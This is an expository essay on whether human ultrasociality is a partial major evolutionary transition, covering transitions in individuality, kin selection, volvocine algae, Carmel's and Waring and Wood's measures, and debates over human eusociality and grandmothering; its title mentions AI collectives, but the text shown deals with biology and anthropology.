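# Human ultrasociality as a partial major evolutionary transition, and what it suggests about AI collectives

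## What is a major evolutionary transition, and why might humans be part-way through one?

A major evolutionary transition is a change that creates a new level of organisation or a new way of storing and passing on information. Single cells joined to form the first animals and plants. Much later, some solitary insects evolved to live in colonies, such as those of honeybees and leaf-cutter ants, in which most members do not breed. In each case, organisms whose ancestors lived and reproduced alone became parts of a larger unit, and natural selection then shaped the larger unit as it had once shaped the parts.

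Humans also cooperate in very large groups with an extensive division of labour, which is known as ultrasociality. Several biologists and social scientists hold that human societies have gone part-way through a major evolutionary transition, with norms, institutions and states restraining private interests without removing them. Others deny that humans are undergoing such a transition at all. The dispute has some bearing on groups of AI systems, because human societies are the best-documented case of intelligent agents that depend heavily on one another but have not merged into a single agent.

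### Two definitions from 1995

The idea took its present form in 1995, when the evolutionary biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry published a book and an article on it. They wanted to explain why cells with a nucleus are more complex than bacteria, and animals and plants more complex than single-celled creatures, when theory gives no reason to expect lineages to become more complex with time. In *The major evolutionary transitions*, Szathmáry and Maynard Smith (1995) suggested that complexity may have risen through a series of large steps that changed how living things store and transmit information. *Early evolution without a tree of life* lists their eight steps, which run from replicating molecules in compartments through chromosomes, DNA and protein, cells with nuclei, sex and multicellular life to colonies and, last, human societies. Human societies are on the list because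 of language.

The two biologists also noticed that in many of these steps, things that could once reproduce on their own can afterwards reproduce only as part of a larger whole. This is true of cells and insects, but not of language, sex, or the switch from RNA to DNA as the store of genetic information, none of which builds a new individual out of old ones. Later writers therefore distinguish a narrower class of major transitions, called transitions in individuality, in which formerly independent organisms become parts of a larger unit that reproduces and undergoes selection as a whole.

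In *The Major Transitions in Evolution*, the philosopher of science Samir Okasha would keep only the narrower class. He finds "the way in which genetic information is transmitted" a murky notion, and he doubts that a general theory could cover events as different as the origin of sex and the origin of the animal body. Szathmáry defends the double definition, arguing that a new channel of information often has to exist before a new individual can work. Cells in a body need a way to pass on their specialised roles when they divide, and an insect colony needs signals. His revised list of seven transitions, which *Viruses and mobile elements as drivers of evolutionary transitions* summarises, still ends with human societies and language.

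Whether humans have undergone a major transition depends on this choice of definition. Speech and culture gave people a second way of passing on information, besides genes, so human history contains a major transition in the broad sense almost by definition. Whether a human society is, or is becoming, an individual is a separate question. According to *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life*, the step to human societies fails this narrower test because it did not integrate free-living entities into a higher-level individual.

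### When a group counts as an individual

*Major evolutionary transitions in individuality* (West, Fisher and colleagues, 2015) gives the most widely usable statement of the narrower test, which has two conditions. Members must have lost the ability to reproduce except as part of the group, and the group must have so little internal conflict that one can treat it as a single organism pursuing its own reproduction.

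Dependence usually grows out of specialisation. A cooperative group forms, its members take on different tasks, and some specialise so far that they can no longer do the others. Specialising is advantageous when returns accelerate, meaning that doubling the effort on one task more than doubles the result. Among higher termites this dependence is complete, because the queen cannot rear her young without workers and the workers cannot produce offspring.

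The two conditions can come apart. West and colleagues score a range of groups on both, and a selection shows the combinations:

| Group | Can members reproduce only within it? | Is conflict negligible? |
|---|---|---|
| Cells of an animal | Yes | Yes |
| Honeybee or leaf-cutter ant colony | Yes | Yes |
| Colony of *Melipona* bees | Yes | No |
| Colony of social aphids | No | Yes |
| *Dictyostelium* slime mould | No | No |
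| Human society | No | No |

*Melipona* bees cannot survive without the colony, but between 5 and 14 per cent of individuals compete to become queens, which is wasteful for the colony. Social aphid queens can still breed if their soldiers are removed. *Dictyostelium* cells live alone for many generations and gather into a fruiting body only when conditions are harsh, and some cheat when they do.

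Humans get a "no" in both columns, but this verdict is about genetic reproduction, and West and colleagues say that the consequences of human cultural evolution for their framework remain unexplored. They also warn against treating the test as a sharp line. In the ant *Formica exsecta*, the colony behaves as one unit when it forages or clears refuse, while the queen and workers are in open conflict over how many males and females to raise. A group can therefore be an individual for some purposes and a set of rivals for others. If that is true of ants, it is at least meaningful to describe humans as "part-way" through a transition.

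### Why relatedness matters so much

How does conflict ever fall low enough? The usual starting point is a rule that the biologist W. D. Hamilton published in 1964. Call the relatedness between two individuals *r*: it measures how much more likely they are to share a gene than two individuals drawn at random from the population. It is 1 for clones, 1/2 for full siblings and 1/4 for half-siblings. Let *B* be the number of extra offspring that the recipient gains from an act of help, and *C* the number that the helper gives up. A gene for helping spreads when

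*rB* − *C* > 0,

or in words, when relatedness times benefit exceeds cost. An animal that forgoes one offspring so that a full sibling can raise three more comes out ahead (1/2 × 3 = 1.5, which is more than 1). The same sacrifice for a half-sibling loses (1/4 × 3 = 0.75).

This explains why help evolves, but many animals help their kin without approaching a transition. West and colleagues therefore ask when the interests of helper and group would coincide. Suppose a young insect can either stay home and help rear *B* of its mother's offspring, to which it has relatedness *r*ₕ, or leave and have *C* offspring of its own, to which it has relatedness *r*ₒ. It should stay when *r*ₕ*B* > *r*ₒ*C*. If the mother mates with one male for life, both relatednesses equal 1/2 and cancel. The condition becomes *B* > *C*, so the insect does best by doing whatever produces the most young, which is also best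 for the family.

Now suppose the mother mates with many males, so that the nest holds half-siblings. Because *r*ₕ is then 1/4, the helper should stay only if *B* is more than twice *C*. If staying would yield one and a half siblings for every offspring forgone, the family would gain if the insect stayed, but more copies of the insect's own genes would be passed on if it left. Bigger rewards for cooperation can make staying the better choice in a given case, but they cannot make the insect's interests the same as the family's.

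The evolutionary record fits this. Bodies that cannot revert to single cells have evolved only where daughter cells stick together after division, so that every cell in the body is a clone of the first. Slime moulds, which assemble from cells that may differ genetically, have never evolved such bodies. In insects, eusociality (cooperative care of young, overlapping generations, and a division between breeding and non-breeding members) has arisen only where offspring stayed to help a mother who either mated for life or reproduced without sex.

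A second way to remove conflict is to make cheating useless. Male bees develop from unfertilised eggs, so a worker is more closely related to her own sons (1/2) than to her brothers (1/4) and can gain by laying eggs herself. Honeybee workers destroy eggs that other workers lay. This is an example of policing, which is any mechanism by which a group stops members from gaining at its expense. Policing in honeybees is so thorough that natural selection now favours workers that do not try to reproduce. West and colleagues regard such cases as exceptions. Policing tends to evolve only to an intermediate level, because each increase in enforcement brings a smaller benefit. Human societies consist largely of people who are not close kin, so they would have to rely on policing, the route that other species have used least.

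Unrelated partners have merged before, however. The cell with a nucleus arose when one microbe engulfed another of a different kind, whose descendants are the mitochondria that supply cells with energy. Biologists call such a merger egalitarian and a merger of relatives fraternal, as *Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions* explains. Mitochondria pass from parent to offspring along with the host, so they leave more descendants only if the host does. This shared reproductive fate aligned the partners' interests, but members of a human society share theirs much less.

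### Selection within groups and between them

Darwin told the same story in terms of groups when he tried to explain morality. *Group selection, a theory whose time has come...again* (2007) quotes his argument that a high moral standard gives a man and his children little or no advantage over others in the same tribe, but a rise in the standard gives one tribe an immense advantage over another. A warrior who takes risks for everyone does worse than the cautious men in his tribe, who share the victory without taking the risks. Yet a tribe with many risk-taking warriors drives out a tribe with few.

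Selection among the members of a group thus opposes selection among whole groups. *Multilevel Selection Theory and Major Evolutionary Transitions* (2007) argues that a transition occurs when selection between groups is the stronger of the two, and that human evolution probably qualifies. Okasha sees no real contradiction between this approach and kin selection, which explains cooperation by genetic relatedness. The cells in a body, for example, are clones, so apart from mutations they have no genetic differences for selection within the body to act on, and almost all selection is between bodies.

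### Algae that stayed in between

The volvocines, a family of freshwater green algae, suggest that a lineage can stop at one stage of a transition. *Genome sequencing of the multicellular alga Astrephomene provides insights into convergent evolution* points out that in most multicellular lineages, no living species remain to show the steps between the single cell and the complex body. Among the volvocines, such intermediate species are still alive.

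The volvocine green algae range from the single-celled *Chlamydomonas* to the many-celled *Volvox*. *Fossil-calibrated molecular clock data enable reconstruction of steps leading to differentiated multicellularity* (Lindsey, Knoll and colleagues, 2024) describes *Gonium* as a flat plate of 8 to 32 cells, all alike. In *Pleodorina*, the reproductive cells start out looking and working like ordinary swimming cells and only later enlarge and divide. *Volvox and volvocine green algae* (Umen, 2020) describes the best-studied *Volvox* species as a sphere of about 2,000 small swimming cells that never reproduce and 12 to 16 large reproductive cells that do not swim. The swimming cells are body cells, like those of skin and muscle, and the parent's age and die once the young spheres have hatched.

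Umen puts the split between the *Chlamydomonas* lineage and its multicellular relatives at around 250 million years ago. Lindsey and colleagues, using one of four models of how fast genes change, place the origin of multicellularity in the group that includes *Gonium* and *Volvox* between the Carboniferous and the Triassic, very roughly 360 to 200 million years ago. These dates are uncertain because the volvocines themselves have left no reliable fossils. Even the most recent date in that range would mean that some lineages have remained colonies of identical cells for an extremely long time while their relatives evolved a division of labour.

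Multicellularity arose twice in these algae, and specialised body cells at least four times, so the living species are not a single series of stages that each lineage is slowly passing through. Okasha argues more generally that intermediate levels of cooperation may be stable in their own right, and that evolutionists too easily take them for stages on the way to a full transition. So even if human societies are somewhere between a troop of apes and a beehive, it does not follow that they are moving towards a full transition.

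### From Spencer's organism to Stearns's question

People compared society to an organism long before there was a theory of transitions. The Victorian philosopher Herbert Spencer made the comparison at length in *The Principles of Sociology*, and the biologist Jakob von Uexküll revived it in the 1920s. It largely fell into disrepute in the following decades, as *Human socio-cultural evolution in light of evolutionary transitions* (Carmel, Shavit and colleagues, 2023) recounts. Spencer described how the parts of a society resemble the parts of a body, but he did not explain how selection could have produced that resemblance, given that people continue to compete with one another in a way that cells mostly do not.

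In 1983 the psychologist Donald Campbell wrote about human "ultrasociality", asking how people came to cooperate on a scale like that of the social insects while still reproducing like ordinary mammals. Peter Richerson and Robert Boyd built on his work in *The Evolution of Human Ultra-sociality* (1997). They observed that in every other species with large and complex societies, the members are clones or close relatives. Humans are neither, and everyone may breed. They argued that if kinship, trading favours and punishing cheats were enough to build large societies without sterile workers, other apes and monkeys should have large societies too.

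Their models gave a reason why trading favours sustains cooperation only in small groups. Two partners can easily keep cooperating if each copies what the other did last time. In a group of ten, a comparable rule might be "cooperate if five others did". But when such a rule is new and rare, hardly any group will happen to contain enough people who follow it, so it never spreads. Cooperation based on kinship or punishment is also limited, because a person has few close relatives and a leader can watch only so many followers.

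On this view, humans added culture, a second system of inheritance on top of genes. Culture allowed cultural group selection, in which norms and institutions spread because the groups that hold them outlast, outgrow or absorb other groups, or serve as models for them. Richerson and Boyd thought the old loyalties persisted alongside the new ones. They expected no easy end to the conflict between large institutions and family and friends over people's allegiance.

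In 1999 they called human societies "crude superorganisms". A superorganism is a group so integrated that it functions as one organism, and human societies are crude ones because they are less integrated than beehives. ProSocial World's *Truth and Reconciliation for Group Selection* (2022) accepts the phrase and calls human evolution "a full-fledged major transition". It also grants that the transition is incomplete, because competition within groups is suppressed but still occurs. These two claims are compatible only if "full-fledged" refers to the kind of event and not to how far it has gone.

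The evolutionary biologist Stephen Stearns asked in the title of a 2007 article, *Are We Stalled Part Way Through a Major Evolutionary Transition from Individual to Group?* In *Hierarchical Selection and the Human Condition*, he describes a possible transition from individual to family to larger group, which farming may have held back by bringing together large numbers of distant relatives.

Some of the disagreement since then comes from people looking at different kinds of transition. Waring and Wood (2021), in *Long-term gene–culture coevolution and the human evolutionary transition*, distinguish a genetic transition, in which biological reproduction moves to the group, from a cultural one, in which groups become the main units that hold, adapt and pass on culture, while genes may stay as they were. Flourishing institutions are evidence mainly for the cultural kind. Humans might make one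 transition without the other, which has no close parallel in the algae or the insects.

Researchers disagree about whether humans have made such a transition. Waring and Wood's *Cultural inheritance is driving a major transition in human evolution* reports that Andersson and Törnberg consider it complete and date it to around two million years ago, while Powers and colleagues also consider it complete but attribute it to institutions. Waring and Wood think it is still under way, with culture taking over from genes and the cultural group from the individual. Stearns raises the possibility that it has stalled. West and colleagues and the biologist Daniel McShea say it is not a transition in individuality. Szathmáry agrees, at least for biological evolution, because he finds human groups "too transitory".

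## How far have human societies come by the measures used for cells and insect colonies?

The claim that humans are part-way through a transition needs a scale, preferably one first developed for other species. *Operationalizing evolutionary transitions in individuality* (Carmel and Shavit, 2020) offers one with four indicators. Size is the number of members in the group. Inseparability means that members cannot survive and complete their life cycle outside it. Reproductive specialisation means that some members can reproduce while others permanently cannot. Non-reproductive specialisation means that members take different forms for other kinds of work, as muscle and nerve cells do.

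Carmel and Shavit (2019), in *Operationalizing Major Evolutionary Transitions*, a draft of the same study, scored nineteen kinds of organism and colony. They recorded size as a number and the other three indicators as present or absent, because they thought finer values too uncertain. A selection gives the idea:

| Group | Members | Inseparable? | Reproductive specialisation? | Other specialisation? |
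|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Tetrabaena* (alga) | 4 | No | No | No |
| *Pandorina* (alga) | 8–16 | Yes | No | No |
| *Pleodorina* (alga) | 128 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Slime moulds | about 1 million | No | No | No |
| Mammals | 10 billion or more | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Naked mole-rats | about 100 | No | No | No |
| Honeybees | 10,000–100,000 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ants | 1 million or more | Yes | Yes | Yes |

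Among the algae, the other many-celled organisms and the animal colonies alike, once a feature appears in one species, every larger species in that category of the table has it too. Carmel and Shavit inferred that members of a loose aggregation first lose the ability to leave, then some of them stop breeding (in insects these two changes appear together), and other specialised forms appear last, in groups of a million or more. Size predicts the stage only within a category, since a slime mould of a million cells scores lower than a *Pandorina* of sixteen.

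Some researchers regard inseparability as the turning point in a major transition. A member that cannot live alone depends on its group's survival, so it has less to gain by cheating. This is plausible, but *Melipona* bees cannot live alone either, and some still compete to become queens.

### The largest polity at each date

Carmel (2023), in *Human societal development*, applied the scheme to the last 12,000 years of human history. For each period he took the largest known polity (a politically independent society of any size, from a band to an empire) and noted when the record size passed another power of ten. He measured specialisation by the number of distinct occupations.

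| When | Society | People | Occupations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before about 15,000 years ago | Hunter-gatherers | 25–40 in a band, several bands to a tribe | 2–4 |
| 15,000–12,000 years ago | Natufian villages of the Levant | A few thousand in all | No sign of an increase |
| About 8,600 years ago | Çatalhöyük, Anatolia | At least 3,500 | No sign of an increase |
| From 5,800 years ago | Uruk, Mesopotamia | About 40,000, or 90,000 with its hinterland | More than 10 |
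| From 5,100 years ago | Egypt | 0.9 million, later 1.6 million | More than 60 by 3,900 years ago |
| 2,500 years ago | Persian Empire | 17–35 million | Not given |
| Roman period | Roman Empire | Tens of millions | Several hundred |
| AD 1500 | China | More than 100 million | Not given |
| Recent decades | China | More than 1 billion by 1982 | 5,412 on a current US list |

The largest polity grew unevenly. It went from thousands of people to millions in about 1,300 years, around the time cities and writing appeared, and then took another 4,400 years to reach a billion.

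Inseparability is harder to date. A few hunter-gatherers who left their band could, with luck, start another, because most of them knew how to do most things. Early farmers could sometimes do the same, and Polynesians did so as late as the twelfth or thirteenth century, when they settled Rapa Nui (Easter Island). A potter or a temple clerk from Uruk could not have founded a working society with a handful of friends. Carmel therefore treats city-states, and every kingdom and nation since, as almost completely inseparable. He does not consider the Greek colonies around the Mediterranean a counterexample, because they kept up relations with their parent cities and other societies.

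Carmel acknowledges that no data exist on how often groups broke away in the distant past. He infers when societies became inseparable from the rise in occupations, so inseparability is not independent evidence. It is also a weaker condition for people than for cells, because a person who needs to live in some society can often move to a different one, while a liver cell cannot move to a different body. Carmel argues that in an inseparable society a person's fate depends wholly on the society's fate, but this does not follow if the person can emigrate.

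The size series and the occupation counts also have problems. The Natufian figure combines villages that exchanged goods and had similar buildings and burials, which does not make them one polity, whereas the later figures count the subjects of a single government. The occupation counts combine workshop remains and Egyptian texts with a modern statistical list, and a government that keeps better records will find more occupations. These problems could not explain a rise from hundreds of people to a billion, but they make the early steps doubtful.

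A more serious limitation is that Carmel records only new highs and deliberately ignores declines, so the record can never fall. If someone rolls a die repeatedly and writes down the highest number so far, the list will climb towards six even though the rolls have no trend. The largest polities have grown, and chance alone would not produce a ten-million-fold increase. But the method cannot show whether a typical society became more integrated, or how long large polities lasted. For over 2,000 years the largest ones fluctuated between 10 and 100 million people, and many broke up. Carmel takes the frequent collapses as a sign that the transition is at an embryonic stage. On that reading, growth supports the hypothesis but collapse does not count against it, so the hypothesis is difficult to test with this kind of record.

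### Where humans depart from the sequence

Carmel himself points out that human societies differ greatly from the algae and the insects, in which the first specialisation is reproductive and appears in groups of hundreds. Human societies larger than a few thousand people have specialised occupations, but even a society of a billion has not developed reproductive specialisation.

On Carmel's terms, a modern state would score "yes" for inseparability, "no" for reproductive specialisation and "yes" for other specialisation. None of the nineteen organisms and colonies in the table has that combination. The 2019 draft argued that non-reproductive specialisation could not come before reproductive specialisation.

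Carmel's explanation draws on the biologist Eva Jablonka. A biological transition works by changing genes, which requires some units to die out and others to multiply. A society can become more complex because its members change their behaviour, and they can learn the new behaviour from people who are not their parents. A cultural transition would therefore not need sterile workers.

This is a reasonable account of the difference, but it weakens Carmel's argument that human history has followed the path of known transitions. If a cultural transition may skip the step that comes first in biology, fewer points of resemblance remain, and he grants that each of them could have arisen without any transition. Nejad Kourki (2025), in *Major transitions in sociocultural evolution*, adds that members can become inseparable without their society becoming something that reproduces. For example, a country's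 citizens may be unable to do without one another even if the country never produces new countries.

The score also depends on how one reads the indicators. For animal colonies, Carmel and Shavit inferred inseparability from whether another member could replace the queen, and non-reproductive specialisation from whether workers came in physically different forms. Naked mole-rats got "no" on both, since any worker can become queen and workers often switch tasks. By the same signs, humans would also get "no" on both, because most adults can have children and human specialisation is typically reversible. Human societies would then have hardly started the transition, although they have gone a long way if dependence on others and occupations count.

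### Four predictions, and some cities that may not fit

Carmel puts forward four predictions by which others could test his hypothesis. As societies become more complex,

- they should regulate and control their members more, which one might measure by counting new regulations each year;
- they should meet more of their members' basic needs, such as food, health and safety, for which the number of government departments is a rough guide;
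- they should win a growing share of conflicts with individuals, for instance in trials of the state against a citizen;
- their population should depend less on the climate.

Carmel has not tested these predictions. Even if they came true, they would be weak evidence, since anyone who thinks states have simply become richer and better organised would expect much the same. The first is the easiest to test against history, because Carmel adds that control should loosen only suddenly, after a collapse such as a conquest, an internal split or a natural disaster.

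In *The Dawn of Everything* (2021), the anthropologist David Graeber and the archaeologist David Wengrow dispute the link between a society's size and central control. They describe large early settlements with little sign of kings or a central administration. At the Trypillia sites in Ukraine, thousands of people lived in rings of similar houses. Mohenjo-daro, in the Indus valley, has no obvious palace. The builders of Teotihuacan, in Mexico, began with great pyramids, but around AD 300, on Graeber and Wengrow's account, they switched to solid apartment compounds that housed most of the population.

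If Graeber and Wengrow are right, very large numbers of people could live together without strong central rule. Teotihuacan would be the harder case for Carmel to explain, because central power seems to have weakened there while the city carried on. But archaeologists may fail to find a palace in a city that had rulers, and the change at Teotihuacan might have followed the sort of internal split that Carmel has in mind. Councils, neighbours and religious custom can also control people closely without a king. Carmel's prediction covers all social control, including these kinds, whereas counts of regulations, ministries and trials measure only what a state does. The early cities are therefore evidence against a steady rise in central control, but they don't show whether social control as a whole increased.

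### From genes to culture

Carmel begins with the size and structure of societies. Waring and Wood begin with inheritance, and their theory has two steps.

The first is that culture is taking over from genes as the main way humans adapt. Genes once limited culture. Stone tools hardly changed for nearly two million years, probably because early humans could not yet learn and pass on much more. Now culture often solves a problem before natural selection can act on it. Caesarean sections save mothers and babies who would once have died. This has weakened selection against difficult births, and a daughter born by Caesarean is slightly more likely to need one herself. The University of Maine's *Culture is driving a major shift in human evolution, new theory proposes*, which presents the pair's 2025 *BioScience* article, gives eyeglasses as another example.

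The second step is that cultural solutions tend to belong to groups. No single person can provide a hospital or a school system. As people depend more on such institutions to survive, the unit that adapts shifts from the person toward the cultural group. This can happen even if groups overlap and people move between them, as long as the groups determine who survives and reproduces. A later section covers the evidence that competition between groups spreads culture in this way.

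To compare the speed of the two systems, Waring and Wood use the breeder's equation in their preprint. Animal breeders use it to predict how far a trait will shift when they select which animals to breed from. Divided by the length of a generation, it becomes

Δ*Z* = *h*²*S* / *G*.

Here Δ*Z* is the change in the average trait per unit of time, *h*² is the share of the variation in the trait that is inherited, *S* is the difference between the average trait of those who pass it on and that of the whole population, and *G* is the generation time. To use invented figures, if *h*² is 0.5 and *S* is 10 units, the trait shifts by 5 units per generation. That is 0.2 units a year if a generation lasts 25 years, but 5 units a year if people pass on what they have learned after one year.

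Generation time is the strongest part of the comparison. Genes take two or three decades to pass to the next generation, whereas someone can repeat a useful trick within seconds. The other two terms could favor either culture or genes. People copy ideas far less accurately than cells copy DNA, although teachers correct mistakes. A learner with many models is influenced less by each, but may also choose to imitate only the most successful. Waring and Wood offer the equation as an aid to reasoning, without measured values. It shows how culture could change faster than genes, but it has no term for groups, so the second step of the theory needs separate support.

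They consider falling birth rates perhaps the strongest evidence that culture is displacing genetic inheritance, because people in richer and better-educated societies have fewer children. This is good evidence that culture can draw people away from leaving as many descendants as possible, but it does not show that the group benefits.

### Two ways to measure the transition

Waring and Wood propose an index for each half of their theory. The first is culture's share in explaining a trait:

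*T*ₚ = *η*²(culture) / [*η*²(culture) + *η*²(genes)],

where each *η*² is the proportion of the differences between people that the factor in question explains. The second is the share of the variation in fitness that lies between groups:

*T*ω = variance in fitness between groups / total variance in fitness.

Fitness here means reproductive success. Both indices should be close to 0 before the transition and approach 1 as it nears completion.

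An invented example shows how the second one works. Suppose two groups have four people each. Those in group A raise 1, 2, 2 and 3 children, an average of 2, and those in group B raise 3, 4, 4 and 5, an average of 4. The average over all eight people is 3. Each group's average differs from 3 by 1, so the variance between groups is 1² = 1. The total variance is the average squared distance of the eight individuals from 3, which is (4 + 1 + 1 + 0 + 0 + 1 + 1 + 4) / 8 = 1.5. The index is 1 / 1.5, or about 0.67, so two-thirds of the variation in fitness lies between the groups.

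Now suppose that B did better because of its medicine, and that A copies that medicine until its members also raise 3, 4, 4 and 5 children. The two averages are then equal and the index drops to 0, although everyone in A now relies on the group's medicine. The index measures how much groups *differ*, which selection between groups requires, so it can fall even as people depend more on their groups. The index also depends on which groups are compared, because the same people belong to families, firms and nations.

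The first index has a similar weakness. If some children in a country learn to read and others never go to school, culture explains much of the difference in reading. If every child goes to an equally good school, genes may explain more of the remaining difference, even though reading is as much a product of culture as before.

Waring and Wood give no value for either index. They say it is difficult, and perhaps impossible, to separate the genetic and cultural shares of a trait such as cooperativeness, and they call for a system of regular measurement. Even so, they estimate that humanity has recently entered the last of three stages, in which culture pre-empts genetic change, though they grant that genes still have an "overwhelmingly large role" in shaping human traits. Stearns took the loosening link between genes and culture as a sign that the transition may have stalled, while Waring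 and Wood think it shows culture taking over from genes.

According to the magazine Nautilus, the *BioScience* article proposes a way to track the transition in both traits and fitness. The University of Maine described long-term data collection as a plan for the near future, so it seems nobody has yet measured the transition in either for humanity as a whole.

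## Are humans eusocial, as ants and honeybees are?

Carmel found no reproductive specialisation even in societies of a billion people, which is the clearest difference between a human society and an ant colony. But many people who have no children, or have finished having them, spend much of their time helping those who do. Some biologists think this is enough to make humans eusocial. Humans share childcare and live alongside parents and grandparents, as eusocial animals do, so the dispute is about whether they are also divided into breeders and non-breeders, and especially whether that division has to be permanent.

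### Mothers who need help

A chimpanzee mother raises her infant almost entirely by herself. *The Role of Ontogeny in the Evolution of Human Cooperation* reports that human fathers, grandparents and others provide about half of all childcare after early infancy, on average across many present-day cultures. Biologists call it cooperative breeding when group members other than the parents help to raise the young. In *The emergence of emotionally modern humans*, the anthropologists Sarah Hrdy and Judith Burkart estimate that it occurs in 9 per cent of bird species and perhaps 3 per cent of mammals. Among primates, only humans and a family of small American monkeys, the marmosets and tamarins, have helpers other than the parents who regularly feed the young.

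Hrdy and Burkart argue that apes with a human life history could not have evolved without such help. Burkart, Cerrito and colleagues (2025) give a demographic reason in *Cooperative Breeding as a Likely Early Catalyst of Human Evolution*. Larger brains take longer to grow, so children stay dependent for longer and mothers have fewer of them. Comparing living primates, they estimate that an ape species without helpers could not maintain its population once its brain exceeded about 665 cubic centimetres. Females of other great ape species have brains of 326 to 434 cubic centimetres, and women have brains of about 1,213. Human ancestors must have passed the limit by having babies closer together, which a mother can do only if someone else feeds the older children.

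*Fundamental problems with the cooperative breeding hypothesis* (Thornton, McAuliffe and colleagues, 2016) objects that help frees resources but doesn't explain why they went into bigger brains rather than more babies or bigger ones. Marmosets and tamarins, which breed cooperatively, have the highest reproductive output of any primates and relatively small brains. This is a good objection to the idea that cooperative breeding *caused* large brains, but a much weaker one to the idea that large brains were impossible without it. The second idea is the one that implies human mothers depend on others.

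### Does shared childcare make a species helpful?

If infants depend on helpers, evolution might favour individuals who help unprompted. Burkart, Allon and colleagues (2014), in *The evolutionary origin of human hyper-cooperation*, tested this on 24 groups from 15 primate species, including three groups of kindergarten children. One group member could work a handle that brought a board with food on it within reach of the others. That individual could never get the food itself, because the board rolled back as soon as it let go of the handle (*The roots of human altruism*). Each species' score was the percentage of late trials in which food reached another group member.

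The amount of care that infants received from anyone but their mothers predicted the scores better than brain size, tolerance at feeding, cooperative hunting or pair bonds did. The children scored close to what the trend among other primates predicted. Burkart and her colleagues concluded that human helpfulness needs no uniquely human explanation such as cultural evolution. If they are right, there is one less reason to think that culture made people cooperative. But the children were giving food to others in their own small group, so the experiment does little to explain why millions of strangers cooperate.

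The link itself is also uncertain. *Data simulations of Burkart et al. 2014* (2021) points out that 11 of the 15 species were represented by one group each, and one group may not be typical of its species. In *Chimpanzees behave prosocially in a group-specific manner*, van Leeuwen, DeTroy and colleagues (2021) found that chimpanzees gave food to group mates even though this left the givers worse off, and that neighbouring communities differed in how much they gave. The high-scoring monkeys all belong to the marmoset and tamarin family and presumably inherited both shared childcare and any tendency to help from the same ancestor, so they are not really independent evidence.

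Thornton and colleagues add that the measure of childcare counts fathers, so a species with devoted fathers and no other helpers can score well. They also note that wild marmosets and tamarins rarely give food to other adults, and that most reported transfers are thefts by the dominant female. *Sex-specific effects of cooperative breeding and colonial nesting on prosociality in corvids* lists other experiments in which cotton-top tamarins and meerkats showed no tendency to help, although both breed cooperatively. Burkart (2015), in *Opposite effects of male and female helpers on social tolerance*, found that among common marmosets, groups with more female helpers gave less. Shared childcare may well have made human ancestors more helpful, but the comparison between species is weak evidence for it.

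### Grandmothers as a helper caste

The best-known argument that humans are eusocial is based on menopause, after which women, unlike marmoset helpers, can no longer reproduce. In *A new eusocial vertebrate?* (2005), Foster and Ratnieks proposed that humans qualify because women spend a substantial part of adult life sterile and helping close relatives, somewhat as worker bees do.

The best data on what this help achieves come from farming communities in eighteenth- and nineteenth-century Finland and Canada. In *Fitness benefits of prolonged post-reproductive lifespan in women*, Lahdenperä, Lummaa and colleagues (2004) traced the families of about 500 Finnish and 2,300 Canadian women. In both countries, a woman had two extra grandchildren for every ten years she lived beyond 50. The average was 11 grandchildren in Finland and 38 in Canada, so two more was a much larger proportional increase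 in Finland.

The more detailed Finnish records suggest how grandmothers helped. Sons and daughters whose mother was still alive started their families 2.4 years earlier and had their first few children closer together. Grandchildren were also more likely to reach adulthood if their grandmother was alive when they were born, especially if she was under 60. She made a difference to their survival only after the age of two, before which they depended on their own mother's milk. If these families had simply been healthier or richer, their children should have had an advantage from birth. A later paper, *Selection for long lifespan in men* (Lahdenperä, Russell and Lummaa, 2007), found that long-lived Finnish men gained no extra grandchildren, which again suggests that the grandmothers' help mattered, and not just belonging to a long-lived family.

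Whether two grandchildren are worth giving up a child for depends on relatedness. A woman's relatedness to her child is 1/2 and to her grandchild 1/4, so

2 × 1/4 = 1 × 1/2.

Two extra grandchildren make up for one child forgone, so ten years of grandmothering is worthwhile if a woman would otherwise have had less than one child in that time. That is very likely at 50 but not at 30. The average Finnish woman in the study had 6.8 children between the ages of 25 and 39, or roughly five in a decade, and it would take ten extra grandchildren to make up for those five. A worker bee helps from the start of her adult life, but a woman gains by helping instead of having children only when her own fertility is nearly over.

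Grandmothering explains why women live on after menopause better than it explains menopause itself. Lahdenperä and colleagues accept that it may not fully explain why women stop reproducing when they do. Competition between generations may explain the rest. If a young wife moves in with her husband's family and there is food for only one more baby, she is related by 1/2 to any baby she has, but unrelated to any baby her mother-in-law has. The mother-in-law is related by 1/2 to her own baby and by 1/4 to her grandchild, so she loses less by letting the other woman have the baby.

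McAuliffe and Whitehead (2005) replied to Foster and Ratnieks in *Eusociality, menopause and information in matrilineal whales* that female short-finned pilot whales also outlive their fertility, so humans are not the only vertebrates with a menopause. If living past fertility and helping relatives is enough to make a species eusocial, some whales may be eusocial too.

### Ants, apes and eunuchs

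The ant specialist E. O. Wilson made a broader claim that did not depend on menopause. He called humans eusocial apes because early humans raised their children together, with some looking after the young while others hunted and foraged. Wilson counted a species as eusocial if several generations lived together and divided the work altruistically. Richard Dawkins and other critics objected that humans do not divide reproduction between castes.

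The biologist Bernard Crespi accepts much of the resemblance but does not go as far as Wilson. *The Insectan Apes* (Crespi 2013) lists ten ways in which humans and social insects have evolved to be alike. Both bring food back to a shared base and divide it, giving extra to the young and to breeding females. Both have members who risk their lives in fights with other groups. Some human and some insect groups farm, and some of each colonise new land by sending out a whole party, which is safer than sending a few founders. Both kill many of their own young when conditions are bad. Crespi likens queens to women aged about 20 to 35, who have babies faster than other apes do and get help from everyone else. But nearly every woman passes through this age group, whereas most female honeybees never become queens.

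Crespi also finds a genetic parallel. Male ants and bees have one set of chromosomes, and men have one X chromosome. A man gives the same X to all his daughters, so full sisters share three-quarters of their genes on that chromosome, just as full sisters among ants share three-quarters of all their genes. A man gets his X from his mother and passes it to his daughters but not his sons, and there is some evidence that paternal grandmothers help granddaughters more than grandsons. Crespi considers this a minor influence because the X holds only about 4 per cent of the human genome.

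Despite all this, he says that humans lack the central feature of eusociality, because healthy women who live long enough typically have children. He explains that babies with large brains require so much energy that helpers can't increase the number of children a mother can have by much. In the Finnish records, the average was nearly seven children. A daughter is as closely related to a full sibling as to her own child, so if she gave up having seven children to help her mother, her mother would need to have nearly seven more, for a total of about fourteen. A second daughter who did the same would bring the total to about twenty, more than any woman in the records had. A honeybee queen can make use of thousands of helpers because she can lay over a thousand eggs a day.

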